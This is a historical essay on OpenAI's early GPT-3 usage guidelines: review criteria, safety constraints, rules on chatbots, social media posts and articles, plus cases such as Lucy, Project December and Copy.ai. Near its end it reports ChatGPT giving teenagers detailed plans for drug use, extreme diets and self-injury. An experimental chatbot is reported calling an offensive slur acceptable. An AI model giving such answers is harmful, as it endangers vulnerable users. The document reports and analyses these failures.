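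The first step was to compare the application with the guidelines. Tingiris concluded that it was one of the uses OpenAI classed as "almost-always approvable", since it had a narrow scope and did not produce open-ended text. He warned that approval was still not guaranteed, because OpenAI judged each application individually. He planned several changes before submitting the application, starting with content filtering.

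The filter was useful even for a program meant to answer only from approved documents, because users could still type anything and GPT-3 still composed the answer. The passages from the file made a relevant reply more likely, but the model could still depart from them. With a filter, the program could check each answer and withhold any that the filter labeled unsafe.

Suppose the shop fills in the form, giving question answering as the main use and ticking the Answers endpoint. For the video, an employee asks about the returns policy, which is in the file, and then asks which medicine to take for chest pain, which the file doesn't cover. The reviewer would want to see the application decline the second question. If it offered a diagnosis instead, the shop's supposedly narrow product would be giving medical advice, which Garg lists as a forbidden use.

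The shop might limit questions to 200 characters, or about 50 tokens, and answers to 100 tokens. If the passages from the file added another 450, each exchange would use 600 tokens and cost 3.6 cents with davinci, not counting any charge for the search. A budget of $100 would cover about 2,800 questions. At 500 questions a day, the shop would spend that in less than six days and would need a monthly quota of about 9 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $540 with davinci or $54 with curie, so the shop would have good reason to test whether curie, the smaller model, answered well enough.

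The shop would find the question about end users the hardest to answer well, because visitors to a help page do not expect to log in, and without logins the shop could not reliably limit each person's use. A reviewer could accept this, since short answers about a returns policy are of little use to a spammer, or ask for another safeguard, such as a cap on questions from one internet address.

The assessment would change if the shop later let visitors upload their own documents. A developer in jkane's thread had noticed that a user could submit a long text as a document and ask the Answers endpoint to summarise it, which would get round OpenAI's limit on summarisers. GPT Answers would need only a small change to allow this, but users rather than the developer would then decide what the model read. OpenAI's rule on new features required the shop to apply again before making that change.

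## How the guidelines sorted applications

If GPT Answers let visitors upload their own documents, its code would barely change, but the visitors would decide what GPT-3 wrote about. OpenAI called applications that gave users a lot of this freedom "open-ended". It considered several factors in its review, and how open-ended a product was mattered a great deal.

### The five questions

The five questions in the September 2020 revision of *OpenAI API* were about whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and how risky it was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI gave these as examples of what it asked, without weights or a pass mark. The answers affect one another. A program that drafts letters about evictions is riskier when tenants use it than when housing lawyers do, because the lawyers would notice if it cited the wrong law. OpenAI could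 reject an application for a use it didn't support, however good the safeguards were. But it expected to support more kinds of application as it gained experience, and to divide the ones that worried it into "finer-grained categories" so that it could approve some of them without approving all.

### Why open-endedness counted for so much

OpenAI defined open-ended applications as ones that "enable frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". By this definition, an application is less open-ended if it limits what users can type, returns only a few words, or requires someone to check the text before it can be used.

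OpenAI said it was concerned about open-ended applications because they were especially easy to misuse. For example, a developer might describe a website that helps students with essays. If the site passes whatever users type to GPT-3, a user can have it write phishing emails, and a reviewer could not have learned that from the description.

A reviewer would also have struggled to test such a site. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop, includes one participant's remark that GPT-3 had an unusually large "capability surface". It could summarise, chat, search, and write essays and code, and because it accepted any input, nobody could work out in advance everything it might do. A narrow application was much easier to test, since a reviewer could spend an afternoon trying most of the requests that, for example,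 a returns-policy helper was likely to receive.

The waitlist gave OpenAI another reason to restrict open-ended applications, though the company did not mention it. If OpenAI had approved them, their users would have had much of the access to GPT-3 that admitted developers had, without applying for it. There would then have been little point in making developers wait.

However, open-endedness is only a rough guide to danger. A narrow program that tells callers whether to go to hospital could kill someone, while an open-ended one that writes limericks on any subject is mostly harmless. This is presumably why OpenAI asked about risk separately.

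### How the constraints work

OpenAI named seven constraints that could make a text-generating application safer: a human in the loop, restrictions on who could use it, post-processing of the output, content filtering, limits on length, active monitoring and restricted topics. They act at different points between the user's request and the finished text, so a developer could combine several.

Restricting the topic takes effect at the start of an exchange. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, which OpenAI's documentation indicated would probably be acceptable. A developer could build one with only a prompt. The application would keep a template containing three sample questions and their answers. Two of the questions are about mathematical terms and have correct answers. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential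 election, and the sample answer is an apology explaining that the bot deals only with mathematics. The application adds the user's question to the end of the template and sends everything to GPT-3. Because GPT-3 continues patterns, it should answer a question about prime numbers and decline one about the Tudors.

This method depends on GPT-3 generalising correctly from three examples, which the software does not guarantee. Limiting input length helps maintain the topic restriction because it leaves users little room to add their own examples.

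OpenAI also limited output length because it worried that GPT-3 would write the kind of long misleading articles that people running earlier influence operations had written by hand. But according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a pilot study of longer texts showed that restricting output hardly affected how often people broke the rules. OpenAI had come to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

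Access restrictions reduce the number of people who can use an application without changing what it can do. A human in the loop slows production to the speed at which that person can read.

Filtering and post-processing happen after GPT-3 writes its answer. A filter determines whether the user sees the text, while post-processing changes it. For example, a program might keep only the first sentence, delete web links, or accept an answer only if it matches an item on a list. The planned musician tagger would have accepted only answers on a list, making it about as narrow as a use of GPT-3 can be.

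Monitoring can help a developer find where the other constraints have failed, though it does not stop the first bad output. OpenAI could monitor applications too. Shevlane points out that a provider can see the prompts sent through its API, so in theory it could notice if the developer of the mathematics chatbot started making it more general than promised.

### Three groups of uses

In its use-case guidelines, OpenAI told developers what it thought of particular kinds of application. No complete copy of the 2021 text has turned up, so this account is reconstructed from quotations and descriptions in Tingiris's book, Shevlane's chapter, and forum threads where developers copied out the rules that affected them. The quotations are good evidence for individual rules but a poor guide to the whole document, because developers had little reason to ask about rules that gave them no trouble.

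The guidelines divided uses into three groups: those OpenAI almost always approved, those it decided case by case, and those it disallowed. In Shevlane's examples, extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, social media posts needed individual evaluation, and spam was prohibited. For the middle group, OpenAI considered how sensitive the subject was, among other things.

The middle group's name is a little confusing, because OpenAI judged every application individually, even one like GPT Answers that Tingiris could place in the first group. In effect, the groups indicated how a review was likely to go. Developers in the first group mainly had to show that their product was what they said it was, while those in the middle group had to persuade OpenAI that their product was safe enough.

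Applications on the same subject could also fall into different groups. OpenAI did not permit tweet generators, for instance, but would consider some other social media tools. A developer in *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* guessed that a tool would be acceptable if it edited text the user had already written.

Summarisers are the best-documented case in the middle group. Under the rule, as a developer quotes it in *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, summarisers to which end users "can submit any content they wish" were "generally not approved" unless they used the content filter and took at most 150 tokens, about a hundred words.

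The developer who asked about the rule wanted to transcribe business meetings, lectures and podcasts and turn them into minutes or study notes. An hour-long lecture might run to 8,000 words, about eighty times the limit. The developer accepted that the tool would fail under the rule as written, but asked whether it might pass if a second program first checked that the transcript came from a lecture or meeting.

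The proposal was sensible because it dealt with the "any content they wish" part of the rule. A student could no longer paste in a conspiracy theory and get back a paragraph ready to share, unless the theory was written up as a lecture. But the proposal did nothing about length, which OpenAI had made a condition of the exception. That condition was severe for this kind of product, since few people need a summary of a hundred words.

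### What OpenAI meant by safety

In September 2020, OpenAI wrote of ending access over "physical, emotional, or psychological harm". The later definition of safety that Tingiris quotes also covered social harm. This addition is useful because a false story can mislead thousands of voters without injuring or upsetting any of them. OpenAI had already banned astroturfing and spam, which fit the later wording better.

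The documentation also had a section on risks. A reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes five of them:

- **False information.** The application might give a wrong answer about health or safety, for example to someone asking whether they need emergency care. OpenAI separately prohibited people from spreading misleading information on purpose.
- **Discriminatory attitudes.** It might persuade users to believe harmful things about a group of people, for example through racist or sexist language.
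- **Individual distress.** It might damage someone's self-esteem or encourage gambling, drug use or self-harm.
- **Incitement to violence.** It might persuade a user to attack a person or a group.
- **Physical damage.** If a developer connected GPT-3 to machinery, unexpected output could injure people or damage property or the environment.

None of these requires a malicious user. Someone can ask an honest question about chest pain and get a dangerous answer. This problem calls for different safeguards than the disinformation campaigns that had worried OpenAI since GPT-2. A rate limit hinders a spammer but doesn't help a patient who asks one question. Restricting topics or having a nurse check each answer might help the patient.

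The two concerns help explain why a reviewer could object to a product whose users were trustworthy or whose output was usually correct. They also made the guidelines harder to predict. A developer who had thought carefully about fraud might not have considered how a rude response could affect someone who was already depressed.

### The ban on posing as a human

The rule, as quoted in the reply to Harish, disallowed applications in which an end user "is misled to believe that generative responses are coming from a human". It covered deception of the end user, who is not always the person reading the text. Flowrite's customers knew that software was expanding their notes into emails, but the recipients might not have known, and the rule as worded did not forbid that. It would have forbidden a company from using GPT-3 to answer customers' emails under an invented employee's name, if those customers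 were the application's end users.

The quoted sentence leaves some doubt about an application that does not indicate whether a person or a program is replying. Its developer has not lied, but users may assume that a person is replying. The answer to Harish was stricter because it treated it as important that users know no human had written the content, so a cautious developer would have added a label.

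### The revisions of 2021

OpenAI's usage policies still end with a dated list of changes. The earliest entry is for 26 February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. The guidelines must have existed before then, and the clarification suggests that some developers had read them differently.

Two weeks later, on 12 March, OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements". This revision probably helped developers in the middle group most, because they could now design a product to meet stated conditions before applying. The 150-token limit for summarisers looks like one of these requirements, although the threads that quote it do not show when OpenAI introduced it.

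The 4 August revision added information about generating code. That month OpenAI began admitting testers to Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on public source code as well as ordinary language. OpenAI later listed malware written with Codex among the risks its guidelines had originally addressed, so the new text may well have covered malware.

The rule on new features also applied to Codex, since OpenAI told developers that approval of a GPT-3 application did not cover Codex. OpenAI also considered whether a proposed use met the guidelines when choosing whom to admit from the Codex waitlist. Developers hoping to use Codex therefore had to think about the guidelines before writing anything, whereas Garg had advised people joining the GPT-3 waitlist that a rough idea was enough.

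On 15 November OpenAI renamed the document "Usage guidelines", added the content guidelines, and changed its lists of almost-always-approved and disallowed uses. The changelog does not list which uses OpenAI added or removed, so it is unclear from the changelog whether the rules became stricter or looser. When OpenAI ended the waitlist three days later, it wrote that it expected to allow "even more use cases over time", which suggests a general trend towards looser rules.

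Revisions to the guidelines were a risk for anyone partway through building a product. A developer in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* complained that an application could stop being permitted halfway through development, and said this had just happened to their own team. None of the changelog's four entries for 2021 mentions chatbots. The change may have been among the detailed requirements of March, or OpenAI may have left it out of the changelog, whose entries are only about a line long.

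### Three illustrations

The following applications are invented, and OpenAI never ruled on them. Their places in the three groups are inferences from the rules quoted above.

A keyword tool for a county archive is an example of an application that was almost always approvable. Twelve cataloguers paste in transcribed nineteenth-century letters. GPT-3 suggests up to eight keywords for each letter, such as "harvest" or "typhoid", and the program discards any that do not occur in the letter. The archive needs approval because more than five people will use the tool, but it should get it easily. Keyword extraction was a generally safe use, and the check against the letter means GPT-3 can add almost nothing of its own.

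The letters could be about anything, including murder, so the input is quite open. This matters little as long as the output is a few words already on the page. If the archive instead asked GPT-3 to describe each letter in a paragraph, the tool would become a summariser and move into the middle group.

An application that summarises complaints for a town council would be judged case by case. Residents type complaints into a form on the council's website, and GPT-3 reduces each one to a single line for the staff who sort them. Anyone can submit any text, which counts against the application. In its favour, the form accepts at most 150 tokens, the program filters the result, and only staff see the summary, so a resident couldn't use the form to obtain propaganda.

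These facts satisfy the exception for summarisers, but OpenAI had said only that it would "sometimes" approve such tools. A reviewer might ask what happens if GPT-3 leaves out a loose ceiling that a resident mentioned at the end of a long complaint about parking. The council could address this by showing staff the full complaint beside the summary and requiring them to read both. If the council accepted complaints of a thousand words, the tool would fall outside the exception and the council would have a much weaker case.

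A company charges subscribers a monthly fee to write to Margaret, whom its website presents as a retired head gardener. GPT-3 writes her replies. The company restricts the subject to gardening, requires subscribers to log in, limits them to two letters a week and filters every answer. This application does better than the council's on most of the review questions, but the guidelines would still disallow it because subscribers wrongly believe that Margaret is a real person.

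The company could fix this without changing the software that writes the letters, by telling subscribers plainly that a computer program was answering them. The ban on posing as a human would then no longer apply, and the reviewer could turn to the remaining risks, such as Margaret telling someone that a poisonous berry is safe to eat.

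## Limits on chatbots

OpenAI had separate rules for chatbots. These would apply to the company behind Margaret even if it told its subscribers that a computer program wrote her letters, because it would still be selling them a conversation with GPT-3. A chatbot is harder for a developer to keep on task than a keyword tool, because the user can change the subject with every message.

### The rules in 2021

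OpenAI's guidelines limited chatbots to those with "a clear business or user-value purpose", according to a reply from the company in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. A shop's parcel-tracking bot, for example, has such a purpose, and a reviewer can check whether its answers serve that purpose.

OpenAI was stricter about bots whose main purpose was conversation. A developer quoted its rules for these bots in another forum thread, *Safety guidance*. OpenAI did not allow "non-platonic" chatbots, meaning flirtatious, romantic or sexual ones. It occasionally approved bots for social conversation that were not meant as companions, but only with "extremely strong controls" on their topics or types of response. It discouraged developers from building them because the standard for approval was high. For example, a developer had to be able to limit the conversation reliably to a few named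 topics. General friendship bots with open-ended topics had to meet the same standard.

Keeping a chatbot on topic reliably was the hard part. A developer who wanted a bot to talk only about films, cooking and football could keep GPT-3 on those subjects most of the time with a prompt containing a few examples. To do better, the developer could add a second program to classify each message and send a fixed reply to anything off topic. Even then, a user who mentioned a film about divorce might go on to talk about their own divorce, and the program would have to detect when the conversation was no longer about films. A strict program would make the bot irritating to talk to, but with a lenient one the bot might not pass the review.

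The developer who started the *Safety guidance* thread was building an open-ended chatbot called Raven. After reading the guidelines, the developer listed in their own words the subjects they understood to be off limits: legal advice, medical advice or diagnosis, financial advice, romantic or sexual conversation, and mental health, including loneliness, depression and anxiety. Another developer replied that, according to the documentation, OpenAI was interested in exploring risky uses if experts took part, such as mental health professionals. Some of the subjects may therefore have been open to developers who worked with the right experts.

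Some people would want a friendship bot because they were lonely, so it is awkward that the bot would have to change the subject when they said so. But OpenAI had a reason to exclude loneliness, because a careless reply could hurt these people most.

Raven's developer also expected trouble over rate limits, because the program made at least a dozen API requests for every chat message. The other developer had asked about this in OpenAI's Slack group and learned that multiple requests might not be a barrier if they improved the reply. That developer thought OpenAI was more concerned about automated scripts that ran up huge bills, and about the model writing at length with nobody responding, since its output could then become unsafe.

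Raven's developer noticed that the guidelines did not mention children, who might use the voice interface the developer was planning. An OpenAI employee recommended filters and age-appropriate content. Someone else suggested asking users who seemed like children to name the tax form that people sign when they start a job. A child could look up the answer, and many adults outside the United States would not know it.

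### Disallowed or merely difficult

The same employee told Raven's developer that the bar for such a chatbot would be high, and that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". Another participant asked whether this meant a high bar or a ban. A developer replied with the passage about social conversation and friendship bots, and concluded that OpenAI did not disallow them but would examine them very closely.

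A further reply, apparently from the employee, did not settle the matter. The writer repeated that the bar would be high for a chatbot that could talk about any subject, because the developer would have to prevent harmful, spammy or unsafe conversations, and explained that "open-ended" meant the bot could discuss "any and all topics".

That definition brings the two positions closer together. If OpenAI approved only bots that kept reliably to named topics, a developer could get a friendship bot approved only by making it less open-ended. A bot that would discuss anything had almost no chance of approval, however OpenAI described this. OpenAI also said plainly that developers could not use the API for open-ended conversational AI.

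The developers' reading was still reasonable, because OpenAI had listed friendship bots "with open-ended topics" separately from the romantic bots it banned, which implied that some might be approved. The difference mattered to anyone deciding whether to spend months on topic controls, as at least one developer in the thread was doing.

### OpenAI's reasons and the developers' objections

When a developer asked why the rules were so strict, OpenAI quoted its general list of risks, including false information in a medical emergency, distress and discriminatory statements. It added that in open-ended conversation, people might become attached to the chatbot or misuse it, or the chatbot might end up giving medical or legal advice.

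Another participant in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* gave an example of the discrimination problem. The participant's team had built an experimental general-knowledge chatbot that gave very good answers to questions such as which places to visit in Hawaii. But when the team asked whether it was racist to use a particular offensive word, the bot answered that it was not. It gave the same answer to variations of the question and to a question about another word. The team had not turned on a content filter, so the example supports requiring filters more than restricting topics. It still shows that good answers about travel were a poor guide to how the bot would behave on other subjects.

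The developer who had asked about the rules objected that OpenAI ignored context. The developer argued that false information from a game character would have no real effect, and that any violence or distress was part of the game's content.

A game's fictional setting is a good reason not to treat every false statement as dangerous. If a wizard in a game tells a player that toadstools cure fever, the player has little reason to believe it. OpenAI evidently accepted some of this argument, since it had let the text adventure AI Dungeon use GPT-3 from the start. But a player who tells the wizard about real chest pain, or a real wish to die, may take the reply seriously, and GPT-3 might answer in character. A developer could deal with this by detecting such messages and replying outside the story. Games therefore still needed safeguards, though there was reason to use different ones from those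 for other chatbots.

The developer also objected that none of the listed risks explained the ban on non-platonic bots, and concluded that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity from "creepy" responses. The developer was right that the list did not mention romance or sex. A better reason for the ban is that users might become attached to these bots, since a bot that professes love is more likely to encourage attachment than one that discusses football. Another reason is that the guidelines did not tell developers how to keep children away from a sexual chatbot.

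Reputation probably mattered as well. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, though this doesn't prove what its motives were four years earlier. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a chatbot that harmed a lonely user would also bring OpenAI bad publicity.

The same developer's complaint that the rules had changed during development is the hardest to answer. OpenAI was still learning how people used GPT-3 and could not promise to keep a rule that turned out to be dangerous. But it could have given notice of changes, or offered an early opinion that it would honour for a few months. Because OpenAI reviewed the product after it was built, the developer bore nearly all the loss when OpenAI changed its mind.

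### Lucy and Samantha

On 25 March 2021, OpenAI promoted a conversational character named Lucy in its post about applications that used GPT-3. Lucy is an eight-year-old girl from *Wolves in the Walls*, a children's book by Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean that Fable Studio had adapted for virtual reality. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 allowed her to have "natural conversations with people".

Fable Studio's *Giving Characters Life With GPT3* reproduces much of the prompt that the company used for a demonstration video. The prompt lists Lucy's age, family and interests, then sets out the conversation. Lucy is living in 1988, cannot sleep because of the full moon, and is looking for shooting stars. She asks the guest personal questions, and eventually asks what the guest has wished for. Then she sees a star, makes a secret wish and says goodnight.

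This prompt gave the conversation a subject and an ending, which should have made it easier to control. But it was only a description for GPT-3 to continue, so a guest could still change the subject. The video was a weak test because Fable had written three of the lines and GPT-3 had generated the rest, apparently including the guest's.

Fable had other controls. It limited the number of people who could use Lucy in an early trial, and it mixed GPT-3's lines with lines written by its staff. When Lucy appeared at the online Sundance Film Festival in January 2021, people helped her write a film about Dracula. According to Fable Studio's *Collaborating with A.I. at Sundance*, the company organised these conversations into stages for inspiration, plot and dialogue. OpenAI wanted chatbots restricted to named topics, and this structure came close to that.

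Lucy was harder to distinguish from a friendship bot. In GamesBeat's *Fable Studio teases AI virtual character Lucy on Zoom and other platforms*, Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, said testers would build "relationships" with her and described friendship as an infinite game. Lucy was also meant to remember people. Kaufman (2020) wrote in *Fable Studio Bets on a Future with AI-Powered Virtual Beings* that the company's characters were for entertainment "and even companionship".

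In GamesBeat's *Fable’s virtual being Lucy takes a tour at virtual Sundance Film Festival*, Lucy's director, Philipp Maas, contrasted her with services such as Replika, which he considered more like therapy or companions. Replika itself had been one of the API's first users, so OpenAI had not always refused companion products. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for accepting Lucy. A reviewer could have cited her scripted lines and small audience as grounds for approval, but a developer without an Emmy-winning studio might have wondered whether a similar character would also be approved.

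Samantha was a much less controlled character. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, put her on a website called Project December in the summer of 2020. According to Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated version of a San Francisco Chronicle story, Rohrer had used someone else's login for the GPT-3 beta. Visitors could talk to Samantha or create their own bots by writing a short description and a sample of how the bot should speak.

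Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used some old messages from his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died in 2012, to create a simulation of her. His first conversation with it lasted most of the night, though he knew he was talking to a program. Over the following months his mood improved and he felt less guilty about having survived her, which he attributed partly to the chats. Jessica's sister Amanda was doubtful. According to Nieman Storyboard, she asked whether he would have to grieve again if the program became unavailable.

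The Chronicle published its story on 23 July 2021, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, which draws on reporting by The Register, OpenAI was worried that people would create racist or overtly sexual bots, and it wanted changes that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he announced that OpenAI was cutting Samantha off. The bot ran for a time on weaker models before he shut it down.

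Rohrer argued that users were consenting adults and that a conversation with a bot was the most private kind there was. Privacy is a serious objection to monitoring, especially for the intimate conversations that worried OpenAI most. Consent is a weaker defence, because people can agree to talk to a bot without knowing how attached they will become. The Next Web (2021) took OpenAI's side and called Samantha a "snake oil project". Under the 2021 guidelines the outcome was almost certain, since Project December let users choose both the character and the subject. Still, if OpenAI wanted to protect people from becoming attached to a chatbot, cutting it off after they had become attached was harsh.

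### ChatGPT and the current rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. The public could ask ChatGPT about almost anything, and no person checked its answers first. It fit the definition of an open-ended chatbot that OpenAI had given Raven's developer.

OpenAI still limited topics, but it now relied on the model to observe many of the limits. Under behaviour guidelines that OpenAI published in February 2023, ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for pornography and, on a touchy subject such as racism, to describe other people's views without judging one group as good or bad (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*). With GPT-3, developers had to build such limits themselves from prompts and filters. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should also follow a developer's instructions ahead of a user's,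 so the developer of a gardening bot could ask it in one sentence to stay on the topic of gardening. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

A developer who had given up on a general chatbot in 2021 could reasonably have resented OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that it controlled ChatGPT's model, filters and accounts, but had to trust developers to run their own products. This is a good argument about misuse but a weak one about attachment, because people can become attached to a chatbot no matter who runs it.

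OpenAI later restricted romantic bots again, this time in the GPT Store, where customers could publish customised versions of ChatGPT. Bai (2024) reports in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that OpenAI banned versions aimed at "fostering romantic companionship". Futurism's Al-Sibai still found many "girlfriend" bots in the store, and OpenAI replied that it removed violations as it saw them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the company is now retiring these customised versions, most of them on 11 December 2026.

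OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 contain no rule that names companion, romantic or open-ended chatbots, and developers do not need prior approval to build one into an ordinary application. However, a chatbot may not promote self-harm, manipulate or deceive people, or exploit their vulnerabilities. Developers may not expose minors to sexual content or allow sexual or violent roleplay involving them. If a product gives tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved, which resembles the exception for experts that developers discussed in 2021.

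OpenAI has been more cautious with ChatGPT itself. In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to use it for erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) reports that he defended the plan against critics. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. The company said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

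The worry about attachment has largely proved justified, at least in that many people have turned to chatbots for company. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. The study found that more than 70% of American teenagers used chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. Altman called emotional overreliance "a really common thing" among young people. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers. There is also evidence for the worry about distress. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers, and ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. OpenAI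 launched a version for teenagers with stronger restrictions in August 2026, but *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found its safeguards did not work as promised. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it failed in five key areas. Neither these tests nor the 2025 study measured how many people were worse off for using chatbots, and Barbeau believed that he was better off.

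## Limits on social media posts and long generated text

OpenAI restricted the kinds of text that applications could produce because generated tweets and articles, unlike a chatbot's replies, reach people who never chose to use GPT-3 and may not know that a program wrote the text. Vetting or warning an application's users could not protect those readers.

### One author, many accounts

Astroturfing works because people take the number of others who hold an opinion as evidence for it. Someone who wants a council to believe that its residents hate a new bus lane needs, say, 200 complaints that seem to come from 200 people. Readers and a platform's software can both spot the same complaint pasted 200 times. Hiring people to write different ones is expensive, and any of them could expose the campaign. GPT-3 could rewrite the complaint in the voice of a pensioner, a shopkeeper or a cyclist, and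 generating the text of each tweet-length version with davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost less than half a cent. Spammers could also use it to vary their messages, though they care more about reaching many people than about looking like a crowd.

However, GPT-3 made only the writing easier. It did not supply the 200 accounts, and opening accounts in bulk without a platform noticing may be harder than writing the text.

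Gizmodo reported an early case in which a bot used GPT-3 to answer questions on AskReddit, one of Reddit's most popular forums. Its replies were fairly elaborate and sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. The writer Philip Winston began looking into the account after seeing a post that expressed disbelief at how long its comments were and how quickly it posted them.

### Automated posting

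OpenAI did not allow applications to post GPT-3's text directly to social media, according to Garg. This ruled out even harmless automated accounts. In the forum thread *Query regarding a product*, a developer wanted to make a Twitter bot but did not want to spend days on one that could never launch. The developer had learned that OpenAI had shut down some older projects, but knew of a bot called GPT-3 Naval that had been running for a while. Another user thought OpenAI would refuse the bot but let people share occasional outputs. AI21 Studio, a rival provider, had a looser rule. Its *Usage Guidelines* allowed automatic posting to audiences of up to 100 people.

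Requiring a person to post each message helped prevent accidents and very large spam campaigns, but someone posing as 200 residents may be willing to copy and paste 200 times.

### Tweet and Instagram generators

OpenAI's rules also covered generated text that people would paste themselves. According to its changelog, OpenAI clarified on 26 February 2021 that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed.

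The new wording was much easier to apply than the original ban on astroturfing, which depended on what someone meant to do. A reviewer can't tell from a tweet generator whether its customers are bakeries or people running fake accounts, and the developer may not know either. OpenAI no longer had to guess once it excluded the whole category, but this also denied businesses like the bakeries a useful tool.

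Developers then had to work out what counted as a generator. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, from September 2021, a developer who understood that OpenAI prohibited ready-to-paste social media text asked about a program more like Grammarly, which suggests changes while someone types. A respondent reasoned that OpenAI wanted to prevent endless misinformation, and that a tool would be consistent with this aim if users had to supply the raw material.

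This reading is reasonable if the tool returns one post for each post entered, because a user then cannot get much more text out than they put in. But an editing tool that offers alternatives would suit an astroturfer very well. The person with the bus-lane complaint already has a post to enter and needs 199 other ways of putting it. A reviewer would therefore have had to ask how many versions the tool returned and how often a user could request more, as well as who wrote the first draft.

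### Short marketing copy

Copywriting companies built some of the best-known early products on GPT-3, and OpenAI's limits influenced which products they built. In *Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on the future of generative AI*, Lu told Asplund that he and his partner, Paul Yacoubian, made about five trial products in a month after GPT-3 came out. The one that caught on wrote marketing copy. Lu said OpenAI had "a lot of limitations" at the time but was open to "shorter form uses". The first version of the marketing product took two weeks to launch, and Lu readily agreed that it was just a wrapper around GPT-3.

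Copy.ai appeared in October 2020 and had 4,100 paying subscribers by the following August, according to Marketing Brew's *From Insta captions to blog posts, AI is now crunching copy* (2021). Andrew Race, a strategist at a digital agency, told the newsletter that he could get 25 versions of a headline in five minutes and that the tool halved his copywriting time. Lu called the results a "first draft". Copy.ai was thus selling text for a person to edit, and customers would probably have wanted a human in the loop even if OpenAI had not.

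Marketing Brew tried the tool on an invented brand, Ryan's Lemonade, and asked for Facebook headlines and posts from the keywords "lemonade, sweet, tart, fresh". The tool wrote each version in less than ten seconds. In one, the lemonade came from "the sun-drenched hills of California" and cost $5 a gallon, though the journalists hadn't mentioned California or a price.

Anyone could have pasted these posts into Facebook, less than six months after OpenAI had clarified its ban on tweet and Instagram generators. The article also lists Instagram captions among the things that such tools could write, though it doesn't name a tool that wrote them. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for approving Copy.ai. It may have treated advertising differently because an advertisement appears under the brand's own name and is not presented as an ordinary person's opinion. It may also have meant the ban to cover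 only the two platforms it named, or have failed to notice what some approved products were doing. A program that can write a post for Ryan's Lemonade can also write one as a delighted customer, so the distinction between advertisements and fake opinions depended on how people used the tool after OpenAI had approved it.

In its March 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI gave fully automated copywriting as an example of something that can help the people who use it while harming "the information ecosystem as a whole". Ryan gains from publishing 50 pages about lemonade, but everyone searching for a recipe has to get past them, even if all the pages are accurate.

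### Whole articles

The rules for articles were stricter from the start. In December 2020, the new owner of a left-wing American news website asked on the Indie Hackers forum whether GPT-3 could write its content. The site was republishing freely licensed articles, and the owner hoped that rewording them would improve its search ranking. A developer with access to GPT-3 replied in the thread, *GPT-3 to generate news content* (2020), that OpenAI did not support this. The developer quoted two "no-quota" uses, presumably ones for which OpenAI would grant no usage allowance. One was automatically writing news articles or summaries on political, economic, medical or sensitive cultural subjects. The other was "scalably generating synthetic articles or blog posts for SEO [search-engine optimisation] purposes".

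The thread also shows why OpenAI might have wanted the second rule. Another participant needed "well over 100,000 articles" for a website and planned to have GPT-3 combine the top 20 search results on each subject into an article that would outrank them all. This person seems to have had no political aim or wish to deceive anyone, but a few hundred people with the same plan could have filled the search results with reworded copies of one another's work.

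The developer who quoted the rules said they had been surprised that OpenAI allowed Copy.ai, and thought OpenAI was slowly moving towards approving longer pieces written with human guidance.

Other companies also found the line between copy and articles awkward. In January 2021 a customer posting as Dancing_Monkey (2021) asked Malcom, the founder of Copy.ai's rival Nichesss, whether it would offer entire blog posts. Malcom answered that this was against OpenAI's terms and its "beliefs on AI ethics". The customer then asked how Copysmith, another GPT-3 company, could "get away with" selling them, and said they had given up a discounted Copysmith deal to pay monthly for its longer text. Malcom had also fixed the length of Nichesss's outputs, but apparently to control the cost of a discounted offer rather than to follow a safety rule.

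By June 2021 developers could offer tools that helped users write a blog post, but not tools that wrote the whole post. In *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?*, somebody wanted a tool that only their own team would use. One reply said the tool could generate ideas and refine the team's text, and another quoted limits from OpenAI's guidelines. Each end user was limited to nine generations a minute, 135 an hour, and three per action, such as pressing a button. The developer also had to prevent anyone from turning the tool into a general text generator.

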